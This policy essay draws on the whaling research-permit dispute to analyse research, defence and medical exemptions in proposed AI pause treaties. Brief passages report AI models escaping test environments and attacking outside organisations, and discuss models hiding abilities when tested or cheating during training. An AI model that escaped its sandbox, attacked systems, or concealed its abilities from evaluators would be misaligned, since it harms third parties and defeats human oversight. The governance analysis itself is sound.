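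Environmental campaigners at first greeted the decision as a "win for science", according to *The ICJ Whaling Case*, a law journal article. It also quotes a paper in *Science* by de la Mare and colleagues, who saw the court's approach as a model for separating science from other agendas in complicated disputes. De la Mare had advised Australia in the case, but his praise for the method seems fair, because judges who were not biologists reached a decision largely from Japan's own documents, without having to settle what science is.

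The method is slow, however. JARPA II had been running for four and a half years when Australia filed its case, and the judgment took almost four more. Australia did not ask for an interim order, so the fleet hunted in the Antarctic for four more seasons while the case was pending. By the time of the ruling, Japan had been whaling under research permits for 27 years. Australia had not challenged JARPA, and the court drew no legal conclusions about it.

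### The IWC's resolution and NEWREP-A

In September 2014 the IWC's members used Resolution 2014-5 to turn the court's factors into instructions for the Scientific Committee. The IWC acknowledged that the judgment bound only Australia and Japan but called it a "highly authoritative guide" to Article VIII. It instructed the Committee to advise on whether a programme's design and sample sizes were reasonable for its aims.

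Members also went further than the court, which had left the choice of objectives to governments. They told the Committee to consider whether data from dead whales would improve conservation and management, and whether researchers could pursue "reasonably equivalent objectives" without killing whales.

The resolution also asked governments to issue no more permits until the Committee had reviewed the programme and the Commission had made its recommendations. IISD's *IWC65 Adopts Resolutions on Aboriginal Subsistence Whaling and Migratory Cetacean Species* (2014) reported that the Commission had just agreed on its work for the two years until its next meeting. A government that honoured the request therefore could not have started a new programme before late 2016. WWF's *Whaling commission shifts toward conservation agenda* (2014) reported that Japan opposed the resolution and said it would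 keep preparing a new programme.

Japan submitted its proposal for a new programme, NEWREP-A, on 18 November 2014, according to the Government of Japan's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program*. Japan planned to kill 333 Antarctic minke whales a year for twelve years, almost 4,000 in all. The programme was meant to improve the information used in the RMP and to build models of the Antarctic ecosystem.

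NEWREP-A answered several of the court's criticisms. It did not target fin or humpback whales, had an end date and a midterm review, and included somewhat more non-lethal work. Its catch target was nearly two-thirds below JARPA II's maximum of 935 minke whales, but only about a quarter below the average number JARPA II had killed.

An expert panel set up by the IWC said Japan's proposal contained "insufficient information" for a full review, according to The Conversation's *Killing whales for science*. The panel also found that Japan had not shown a need for lethal sampling, as Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) reports. In June 2015 the Scientific Committee could not confirm that Japan had done enough to justify lethal sampling, according to a joint diplomatic protest described by the Irish government's news service, MerrionStreet.ie. Japan issued the permits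 anyway, and its whalers killed 333 minke whales in the 2015/16 season, 230 of them female.

The new programme exposed a weakness in the court's test. If a court may not question a programme's aim, a government can choose one that requires dead whales and then defend the hunt as a reasonable way to pursue it. Japan wanted to know the whales' ages to refine the RMP, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said killing was "indispensable" because no other method could yet supply the data. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran Japan's Antarctic programmes, says NEWREP-A's main objectives were aimed at preparing for commercial whaling of Antarctic minke whales. Under the 2014 ruling, that would not by itself have made the permits invalid.

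It is unclear whether NEWREP-A would have passed the test. Its planned catch was smaller and its actual catch matched the plan, but Japan would again have had to show that it had seriously considered other methods, and the reviewers had found its case inadequate.

### Japan's 2015 declaration

On 6 October 2015, before the fleet sailed, Japan made sure that the court could not decide by replacing its 2007 declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction (Government of Japan, 2015). It still accepted jurisdiction in general, but not in disputes about "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea". Japan needed nobody's consent, and it reserved the right to amend the declaration again at any time with immediate effect.

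Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained the change by pointing to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own procedures for settling disputes. *A statement against the departure of research whaling fleets* (2015), from the Japanese campaign group IKAN, said the purpose was to avoid further lawsuits, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. Japan's explanation had some substance, since tribunals under the convention can issue binding rulings and the convention requires states to cooperate in conserving marine mammals. But a state that challenged NEWREP-A there would have had to base its claim on that general duty rather than directly on Article VIII.

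No state brought such a case. In 2016 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted another resolution, which stressed that governments should receive its recommendations before they issue permits. By then Japan had completed the first season of NEWREP-A, and it continued to issue its own permits until it left the IWC in 2019.

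## What a research exemption would let through in an AI pause

Most proposals for a pause on frontier AI would let some research continue, because their supporters want to use the time for safety work. Some of that work needs capable models, so a government that wanted to keep building them could describe its training runs as safety research, as Japan described its Antarctic whaling as scientific research.

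### Why a pause would keep some research

Safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment), how to detect dangerous abilities, and how to keep control of a system that misbehaves. In June 2026, Anthropic said it wanted the option of a pause partly so that alignment research could keep up with the technology, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

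Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, made the case in more detail that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to understand dangerous AI, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he thinks one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants to slow development, not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

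*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a simple model of why speed matters. Safety research raises the level of ability that a developer can handle safely, while general AI research raises the level it has built. The danger comes when a developer builds AI that is more capable than it can handle safely. If developers replace each generation of models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from it.

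These arguments are good reasons to let researchers keep studying existing models during a pause, but much weaker reasons to let them train new ones. The case for new training is that some failures may appear only in more capable systems, and that researchers may have to observe training to learn how a bad habit arises. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that testers have to draw out dangerous abilities, including skill at AI research, to measure them, and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability.

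Scher and colleagues point out that early AI systems assigned to alignment research may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them carries more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The most useful models for safety research may therefore be the ones a pause is meant to prevent.

### How far safety and capabilities research overlap

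Safety research has sometimes made AI systems better at tasks in general, which is the aim of capabilities research. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make models follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method soon helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

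Safety tests can also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rose largely in step with general ability. A developer could raise its score on such a test just by building a more capable model.

More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and finds that gains in ability and safety are only partly correlated. How well an agent plans and uses its tools is largely independent of whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Training aimed at safe behaviour reduced that weakness much more than a general gain in ability would predict. Developers can apparently make an agent safer without making it much more capable, but the lessons of safety research might still help someone build a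 stronger model.

Useful discoveries don't always need much hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. A small safety lab could make such a discovery, perhaps by accident.

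Large runs are valuable for a different reason, which is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. Some of the most important innovations also bring different benefits at different scales. A laboratory allowed one large run could find out which of its small-scale discoveries still work at scale. Even if its only aim was safety, it would gain information that its competitors lacked.

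Safety research done by AI systems may overlap the most with capabilities research. Claude-based agents have already done well on one alignment problem, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. To do this, an agent has to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Someone could then set the same agent to work on a capabilities problem.

How much a research project adds to AI's general ability depends mostly on the kind of work involved. Probing an existing model for deceptive behaviour probably adds little, while inventing a better training method or training a larger model adds a good deal, whatever the researchers intended.

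Anthropic recently set its own limit based on what a model is used for. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

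Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026) is more positive in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks.

Either wait would achieve less if staff could relabel their work as safety research. Suppose they use a new model to find a better way of catching other models that cheat during training. This is safety research, but a model that can't cheat may also learn its tasks better. Anthropic has to decide whether to count the work as safety or capabilities research, much as Japan decided whether its whaling was science. However, the company has begun working with outside evaluators who get roughly the same access as employees, so they may at least see how it decides.

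### The exemptions in the MIRI draft

Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations. These may include training runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, overseen by the agency. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the agency may grant a presumption of approval. The Director-General must consider the activity safe, and either the United States or China can veto the exemption.

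Article VIII sorts research into permitted, controlled and prohibited work. The agency's Research Controls division decides which research is controlled and which is prohibited, and no party may conduct, fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research is restricted, meaning controlled or prohibited, if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. This test depends on what the work would do, whereas the Whaling Convention's depended on what the killing was for. A training method that made models both more honest and much more capable would therefore be restricted, however good the inventor's intentions.

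Article IV(4) is weaker in this respect because it names "safety evaluations" without defining them. The table compares it with the clause Japan used.

| | Whaling permits | Safety-evaluation runs in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The government of the whalers | The agency, unless the United States or China vetoes |
| Standard | The killing is for scientific research | The Director-General considers the activity safe |
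| Expert review | The Scientific Committee comments but can't refuse | The agency can refuse |
| Limit on quantity | None | None |
| Supervision | By the government that issued the permit | By the agency |
| Product | Whalers must process the carcasses; the government decides about the proceeds | The agency can ask for copies of the model; Article IV sets no limit on later use |

Requiring outside approval would remove the worst feature of the whaling clause, which lets a state exempt itself by writing its own permit. But the United States and China are also the two most likely applicants, and each has a reason to approve the other's training run if it wants approval for one of its own. Other parties couldn't stop them from trading approvals.

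Read literally, the draft also requires the American and Chinese inspectors who approve monitored runs to approve exempted runs. This adds a second check, but the same two governments would be responsible for it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads the decision more widely. Its fifteen-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. An exemption needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. The United States and China could neither approve a training run on their own nor block one that ten others supported. This would make trading favours harder, but it would also make the two powers less willing to join.

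### Research exclusions in existing law

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models on the EU market, has two broad exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

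Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention similarly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Such exclusions make sense in laws that mainly regulate how people sell and use AI. But developers train a model before they release it, so in a pause, a clause like Article 2(8) would exempt nearly all the training that the pause is supposed to stop. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by applying its limits to every training run, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

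Under the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States, the new federal agency's rules would largely determine how much frontier research could resume after the halt.

A dispute in Europe shows how hard it can be to say where a research exclusion ends. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already given documents to the Commission's AI Office voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient.

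Lawyers contacted at the time argued that the research exclusion puts such tests outside the Act. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, which is hard to apply to a model that has never entered the market.

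An agent that breaks into a real company has plainly left the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended these break-ins, so they may not count as real-world testing. The Commission probably has a better argument under the duty to assess risks, because a developer that failed to foresee an escape made that mistake before the agent got out.

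As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had sent only requests for information and said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

### A 5×10^24 FLOP run for "alignment evaluation"

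Suppose a state asks to exempt a training run of 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the Strict Threshold. The state says it wants to learn whether a capable model hides its abilities when it recognises a test. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train gpt-oss-120B, a model it made public in 2025. With 5,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, the state could finish the training in a little over three weeks.

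The factors that the International Court of Justice applied to Japan's whaling would require evidence of the following kinds.

| Factor in the whaling case | Question about the run | Evidence the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Why train a new model at all? | Tests of existing models, and the reasons they fall short |
| Scale | Why 5×10^24 FLOP? | A comparison with a series of smaller runs |
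| Choice of sample size | How many models does the study need? | A calculation of the smallest effect it could detect |
| Gap between target and catch | Did the run follow the plan? | Chip records and copies of the model saved during training |
| Time frame | When does the project end? | Dates for the training, the tests and the disposal of the model |
| Scientific output | What will others learn? | Hypotheses registered in advance, and results that reviewers can check |
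| Coordination | Could several states share one model? | Offers of access to foreign researchers, and their replies |

The state would struggle most to show that it needs a new model. Many existing models are above the Strict Threshold, and anyone can download gpt-oss-120B and test it for this behaviour. The state might answer that it needs copies saved throughout training to see when the behaviour begins, and that OpenAI hasn't published these. But the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published such copies for OLMo 2 32B, which took roughly 10^24 FLOP to train, along with the training data. The state would have to explain why studying that model wouldn't be enough.

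It would also have to consider smaller runs. Training four models with 3×10^22, 10^23, 3×10^23 and 9×10^23 FLOP would take 1.33×10^24 FLOP in total, about a quarter of the proposed amount. If the behaviour grew steadily from one model to the next, researchers could estimate how strong it would be at 5×10^24. But they could miss a behaviour that appears suddenly in larger models. That risk is the best argument for the large run, but the state would need some sign of a sudden change, perhaps from the larger models that companies already have.

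A single model is also too small a sample. If the state trains one model and finds that it hides its abilities, nobody can tell whether the training method was the cause, because there is nothing to compare it with. To compare two methods, researchers could train two models with each, using 9×10^23 FLOP per model. The total would be 3.6×10^24 FLOP, less than the single run, and no model would cross the Strict Threshold. If the state still insisted on training one large model, others would have reason to suspect that it mainly wanted the model itself rather than the research.

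The plan for testing the model would be further evidence of whether a study is safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. For alignment research, the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9 per cent. A serious safety study would specify which attacks the testers will try and which results would count against the model. A plan that promises mostly average scores on standard tests describes a capabilities study.

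The state might later stop at 2×10^24 FLOP and report that the results were still useful. That would undermine its claim to have needed 5×10^24, just as Japan's smaller catches undermined its target of 850 minke whales.

Scientific output would be harder to judge than it was for whaling, because a pause also restricts what researchers may publish. If the run produced a better training method, Article VIII might forbid the state from sharing it. Reviewers would have to read some results in confidence. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify research limits, and two of them would suit this case. Researchers could register their plans for controlled research in advance, and inspectors could review papers before publication.

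On these facts the agency should refuse the request. A joint project would have a better case if smaller runs had already revealed a sharp change in behaviour just below 10^24 FLOP. But a state could also do what Japan did with NEWREP-A and choose an aim that requires the forbidden activity. It could propose to study models trained by its own new method with 5×10^24 FLOP, which it can't do without training one. The agency would therefore need the power to refuse such research when the risk outweighs the value of the answer.

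### What remains after the experiment

Japan could sell the meat of a whale only once, but anyone who holds a trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can copy the model for almost nothing. The weights of gpt-oss-120B take up about 60 gigabytes, so they fit on a memory stick, and the model runs on a single H100 GPU.

When the alignment evaluation ended, the state would still have its model. Article IV limits training but not inference, so the state could sell access to the model or use it for AI research, unless the agency had attached conditions to the exemption. It could also keep improving the model within the draft's limits on post-training. Developers could train smaller models on the model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so pass on some of its abilities without copying the weights.

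Japan needed a new hunt every year to have whale meat to sell, which gave it a reason to keep its research programme going. A single exempted AI training run, by contrast, could produce a model that earns money for years, so a state might not need a second permit but would have more to gain from the first.

Methods would be even harder to take back. The researchers would remember which data, settings and fixes had worked, and no inspector could delete that knowledge. The project would also keep a team in practice. Research permits let Japan keep its factory ship and crews until it resumed commercial whaling in 2019, and an exempted run could let a state keep a national AI developer in the same way. If the state later left the treaty, it could start a forbidden run without first recruiting and training people.

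Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development number only in the hundreds, so a single project could employ a large share of a country's experts. They mention the International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar fund could pay frontier researchers to test existing models. Governments would then have less excuse to approve large training runs just to keep their experts employed.

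### Caps, collective approval and custody

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can allow research on very dangerous materials while limiting their quantity. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may hold up to one tonne of these chemicals in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility open to international inspection, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Inspectors can check these limits, like a cap on whaling permits, without judging the quality of the science.

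One tonne could still kill a great many people. But member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, so the cap rules out an arsenal on anything like the old scale.

A cap on exempted training runs would have to apply to all parties combined. If each of 100 states could train one model with 5×10^24 FLOP, there could soon be 100 such models for someone to steal or misuse. The parties might instead share one exempted run a year and lower its maximum size as algorithms improve. This would prevent a permanent national training programme in the name of research. It couldn't guarantee that the permitted model was safe, so the parties would also need a good way to choose the project.

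Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that wanted to keep using CFCs for an essential purpose after the phase-out had to nominate the use and the amount. An expert panel reviewed the request, and the parties jointly decided whether to grant an exemption for a limited period. The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, with no feasible alternative. The country also had to show that existing or recycled stocks couldn't meet the need. Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers, and these exemptions ended in the mid-2010s as manufacturers switched to other propellants.

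The rule about existing stocks would suit AI particularly well. A state would have to show that no existing model could serve its research, and the request for an alignment evaluation would probably fail on that requirement alone.

Collective approval can still be generous to a powerful applicant. When developed countries were due to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, the parties let the United States keep using more than a third of its 1991 amount for purposes it considered critical. American farmers got much more than opponents wanted, but they had to justify their needs repeatedly, and the exemptions shrank and then ended about a decade later. Japan's catch under research permits, by contrast, grew for most of its first two decades.

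Neither a cap nor a vote controls what happens to a model after training. Regulators can order a developer to delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But an inspector who watches a company delete its files can't be sure that no other copy exists.

Some researchers try to make a model safer by suppressing particular abilities, a technique called machine unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that this can work, though some legitimate uses are lost, and that methods for avoiding hazardous abilities are not always reliable. A state shouldn't be allowed to keep an exempted model just because it promises to remove the dangerous abilities.

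Health authorities faced a similar problem with smallpox, since a laboratory can grow more of the virus from a single sample. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official repositories, now in the United States and Russia. A World Health Organization committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, and the organisation inspects both sites. The system has worked fairly well, but samples can survive outside it even when nobody is trying to hide them. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

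Controlling an exempted model from the first day of training would therefore be safer than looking for copies afterwards. The MIRI draft protects the developer's secrets by forbidding inspectors to carry storage devices out of a training site, but Article IV has no matching rule for the developer. The parties could require exempted runs to take place at a jointly guarded site and the weights to stay there. Researchers would send in their tests and receive the results, and the site would delete the model on a date set in the permit.

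Such a rule would also discourage applications from states that wanted to keep the model, while still letting a state run the research if it wanted only to answer a safety question.

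## Exemptions for defence, subsistence and approved applications

Indigenous hunters kill roughly 300 to 400 whales a year with the Commission's permission. Paragraph 13 of the Schedule sets the limits for this aboriginal subsistence whaling, in which native communities hunt mainly for their own use. A government can't grant itself this exemption because, as Alexander explains, each limit needs a three-quarters majority, like any other change to the Schedule.

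### Limits for named communities

A government that wants a subsistence catch limit must first describe the community's cultural and nutritional need for the hunt. The Scientific Committee then calculates how many whales the hunters can safely strike, including whales they hit but lose. The safety of the stock takes priority over the need. *Empirical estimation of safe aboriginal whaling limits for bowhead whales* describes one formula the IWC considered. Under that formula, if Alaskan hunters' need more than doubled, the limit late this century would be lower than they wanted.

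The table compares the IWC's yearly limits for 2019 to 2025 with the catches in 2022, the latest year in the IWC's list. The limits continue unchanged for six years from 2026, according to *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*, a report from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and fisheries.

| Hunters | Species | Yearly limit | Killed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska and Chukotka (Russia) | Bowhead | 67 | 68 |
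| Chukotka and Washington State | Gray | 140 | 124 |
| West Greenland | Minke | 164 | 149 |
| West Greenland | Fin | 19 | 4 |
| West Greenland | Humpback | 10 | 1 |
| West Greenland | Bowhead | 2 | 1 |
| East Greenland | Minke | 20 | 17 |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | Humpback | 4 on average | 1 |

The Alaskans did not break the rules by taking 68 bowheads, because hunters can carry over some unused strikes. For 2026, the carry-over raises the bowhead limit to 100 strikes, 93 of them shared among 11 Alaskan villages, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Approve 100 Bowhead Whales for Alaskan Eskimo Hunts*.

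Without carry-over, the limits add up to 426 whales a year. Hunters killed 365 in 2022, about as many as the 357 they killed in 1986, the first year of zero limits for coastal whaling. Alaskan hunters now take more bowheads than they did then, and Chukotkan hunters take fewer gray whales.

### Why the hunt stayed small

The history of the Alaskan hunt suggests that the limits mattered. Until 1977 Alaskan hunters could kill as many bowheads as they needed. That year they struck more than 100 and lost most of them. The Commission feared for the stock and withdrew the exemption. The United States considered objecting but decided against it, and in December 1977 the members agreed on a limit of 18 strikes for the following year. The limit rose later, after surveys found far more bowheads than scientists had expected.

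Restrictions on trade also remove most of the reason to expand a hunt. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1991) allowed the bowhead hunt only if the meat and other products were for local use. US rules go further: hunters may not accept payment for taking part, and they may sell whale products only as native handicrafts. Japan's research programme, by contrast, needed meat sales to pay for its next expedition.

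Greenland's hunters sell some of their meat for cash, partly through shops. In 1981 an IWC working group accepted that subsistence can involve some trade, but it didn't settle how much. Campaign groups later reported that restaurants in Greenland were serving whale to tourists. At the IWC's 2012 meeting, Denmark asked on Greenland's behalf for somewhat higher catch limits, and members refused by 34 votes to 25.

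The old limits expired that year, which left the hunt without a clear legal basis. According to Alexander, Denmark announced it would apply its proposed limits until the Commission agreed on new ones. Greenlanders killed 198 whales in 2013 and 176 in 2014, compared with 203 in 2011 and 167 in 2012. Members approved new limits in September 2014.

So the catch didn't rise sharply when the agreed limits lapsed. This may be because Greenland has only about 56,000 people, which limits demand for whale meat. Another possible reason is that Denmark needed votes at the next meeting, so it had good reason to stay within its own proposal. Two seasons are too few to tell these explanations apart.

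Because hunting limits need collective approval, other members can block them to gain leverage in other disputes. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked the bowhead limit for several months in a dispute that had little to do with bowheads. Alexander describes a similar threat to the 2008–2012 limits, which American diplomacy overcame. In 2018 members therefore agreed to renew the limits automatically every six years from 2026, provided that the Scientific Committee finds no harm to the stock and no hunting country asks for a change (IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*). Digital Journal reported that the package passed by 68 votes to 7.

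Automatic renewal suits whaling quotas because a catch of 164 minkes does about as much harm one year as the next. It would be a mistake for exempted AI training, since the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year.

### Fifty minke whales for Japan's coastal towns

From the late 1980s Japan repeatedly asked the Commission for a new category, small-type coastal whaling, to cover four towns (Abashiri, Ayukawa, Taiji and Wada) where small boats had long hunted minke whales. It usually asked for 50 whales a year. Japan argued that whaling was central to the towns' culture and diet, and that the Commission accepted the same argument from Alaska and Greenland.

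Opponents answered that the boats belonged to businesses that sold meat on the open market. They also feared that Norway or South Korea would claim the category next. The Commission refused every request, including one in 2014 for only 17 whales, which failed by 39 votes to 19.

Japan had a fair point about biology, since the minke stock was in better condition than the bowhead stock had been when Alaska got its first limit. But the subsistence exemption also depends on who hunts and what they do with the meat, and the towns resembled Norway's whalers more than Alaska's in both respects.

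The refusals didn't save many whales. In 2002 members again turned down a request for 50 minkes, and that year Japan's coastal boats killed 50 under research permits. By 2019 they had killed 1,585 whales this way, or about 88 a year, according to the IWC's list. The Commission might have done better to grant the request in return for an end to coastal research permits, although it had no power to enforce the bargain. A strict rule for one exemption achieves little while a state can use another exemption that it controls.

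The whaling record therefore supports exemptions that members set together, but it is weak evidence that joint approval kept catches down. Subsistence catches stayed level while Japan's research catches grew for almost two decades. However, Alaskan villages had no factory ship to keep busy and no national market to supply, so their hunts might have stayed fairly small under any rule. The best evidence is the change in 1977, because the same hunters, with much the same needs, killed fewer whales once they had a limit. This suggests that members who approve an exemption together can set a numerical limit and hold the user to it, whereas a government that exempts itself has no reason to choose a low limit.

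### Defence

AI proposals and laws contain both kinds of exemption. The table shows who would control each one in a pause, and whether it could let through a general-purpose model, the type a pause is meant to stop.

| Exemption | Who grants it | Limit on size | Could a general-purpose model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence exclusion copied from European law | Each state, for itself | None | Yes |
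| Approved applications in the MIRI draft | The agency, unless the United States or China vetoes | None | Apparently |
| Models that predate the MIRI draft | The treaty itself | 10^23 FLOP for each further training run; none on use | Yes |

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence entirely. It also lets each party exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as they are consistent with international law.

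The Act's exclusion is understandable, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. But a model that is dangerous because nobody can control it is just as dangerous when an army owns it.

A defence exclusion in a pause would also most help the states best able to continue training frontier models. The United States and China have leading AI developers, large stocks of chips and armed forces that want better AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If defence work were exempt, either government could let its best laboratory keep training models by becoming the laboratory's customer. A country with no frontier developer would have the same right but could make almost no use of it.

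A defence exemption could let frontier training continue even if it covered only systems used "exclusively" for defence, as the AI Act's does. Suppose a defence ministry commissions a model to analyse intelligence reports and write software. The same model could help design its successor. If the ministry later released it for civilian use, the Act would apply, but the training would already have happened. Secrecy would add to the problem, because a rival that couldn't see the size of a military training run would have to assume it was large.

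Nuclear safeguards include a narrower exemption. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a naval reactor, but it must keep the International Atomic Energy Agency informed of the total quantity. Inspectors therefore know how much material has been withdrawn, though they can't see how the navy uses it. A pause could treat military use of existing models similarly. It couldn't safely exempt training this way, because a single very large run might create what the treaty forbids.

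The MIRI draft has no defence exemption. Its training limits bind each government as well as the companies under its jurisdiction, so they cover the armed forces too. However, Article VII allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that some militaries and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring at all, and they concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

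Gentler inspection would have to detect violations quickly. A military data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours, so a monthly visit could miss the whole run.

The draft's better tool for such sites is to restrict the connections between chips. With current methods, training needs far more data to pass between chips than inference does. Slow cables would therefore let an army use an existing model on secret material while making it very hard to train a new one. Inspectors would check the cables without having to read the army's data. The method would become less useful if developers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research into this.

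Negotiators should expect pressure to exempt defence entirely, because the American and Chinese armies are very unlikely to welcome each other's inspectors into their AI training facilities. If the choice is between that exemption and a ban on all military training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the ban would be much safer, and armies could still use the models they already have.

### Medicine and self-driving cars

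Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft, which covers safety evaluations, also lets the agency exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General".

Some specialised models do need such an exemption. ESM3, which models proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, and Evo 2, which models DNA, took about 2×10^24. Both are at or above the limit, though neither could plan a project or write a computer program. They raise a separate worry about biological weapons, which a purely medical label could hide. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein structures, took about 3×10^21 FLOP and would have needed no approval.

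The clause exempts activities without describing the models, so a company could ask to train a large general-purpose model because it wants to sell it to hospitals. The company need not be dishonest. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built its research model EMMA on Google's general-purpose Gemini because broad knowledge of the world helps a car deal with unusual situations, and a better general model might well improve the driving.

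Article VIII already requires that research on applications not advance general abilities. The drafters could add the same condition to Article IV(4). The agency would then judge a medical model by what it can do outside medicine.

Inspectors could partly check this before training began. A model trained only on scans or protein sequences is unlikely to learn to program well, but one trained on a large share of the public internet might. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the model and order a halt if it finds worrying abilities. This is an advantage over whaling, where a kill couldn't be reversed, but it works only if the agency tests often and nobody has already copied the weights.

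Many applications wouldn't need a new model. In 2023 researchers in Switzerland made the medical model Meditron-70B by training Meta's Llama 2 further on about 48 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of medical text. Under the draft they would have had to report the run and get approval, but it took roughly 2×10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the limit on post-training. The agency could therefore refuse to exempt a new medical model until the applicant had tried to adapt an existing one.

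A limit on size would still be useful, because the Director-General will sometimes misjudge what is safe. The subsistence limits for whaling set how many whales may be taken from each stock and name the communities that may take them. An equivalent rule would cap the total computation for all exempted medical runs in a year, name the developers and forbid them to use the model for other work. Developers would then compete for a fixed allowance, so each would have a reason to expose a rival that was building a general-purpose model.

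### Models trained before the treaty

The largest exemption in the MIRI draft lets anyone keep using a model that predates the agreement, however large, without applying. This was unavoidable for models whose weights are public, but the exemption also covers models that companies keep on their own servers, and those could be withdrawn.

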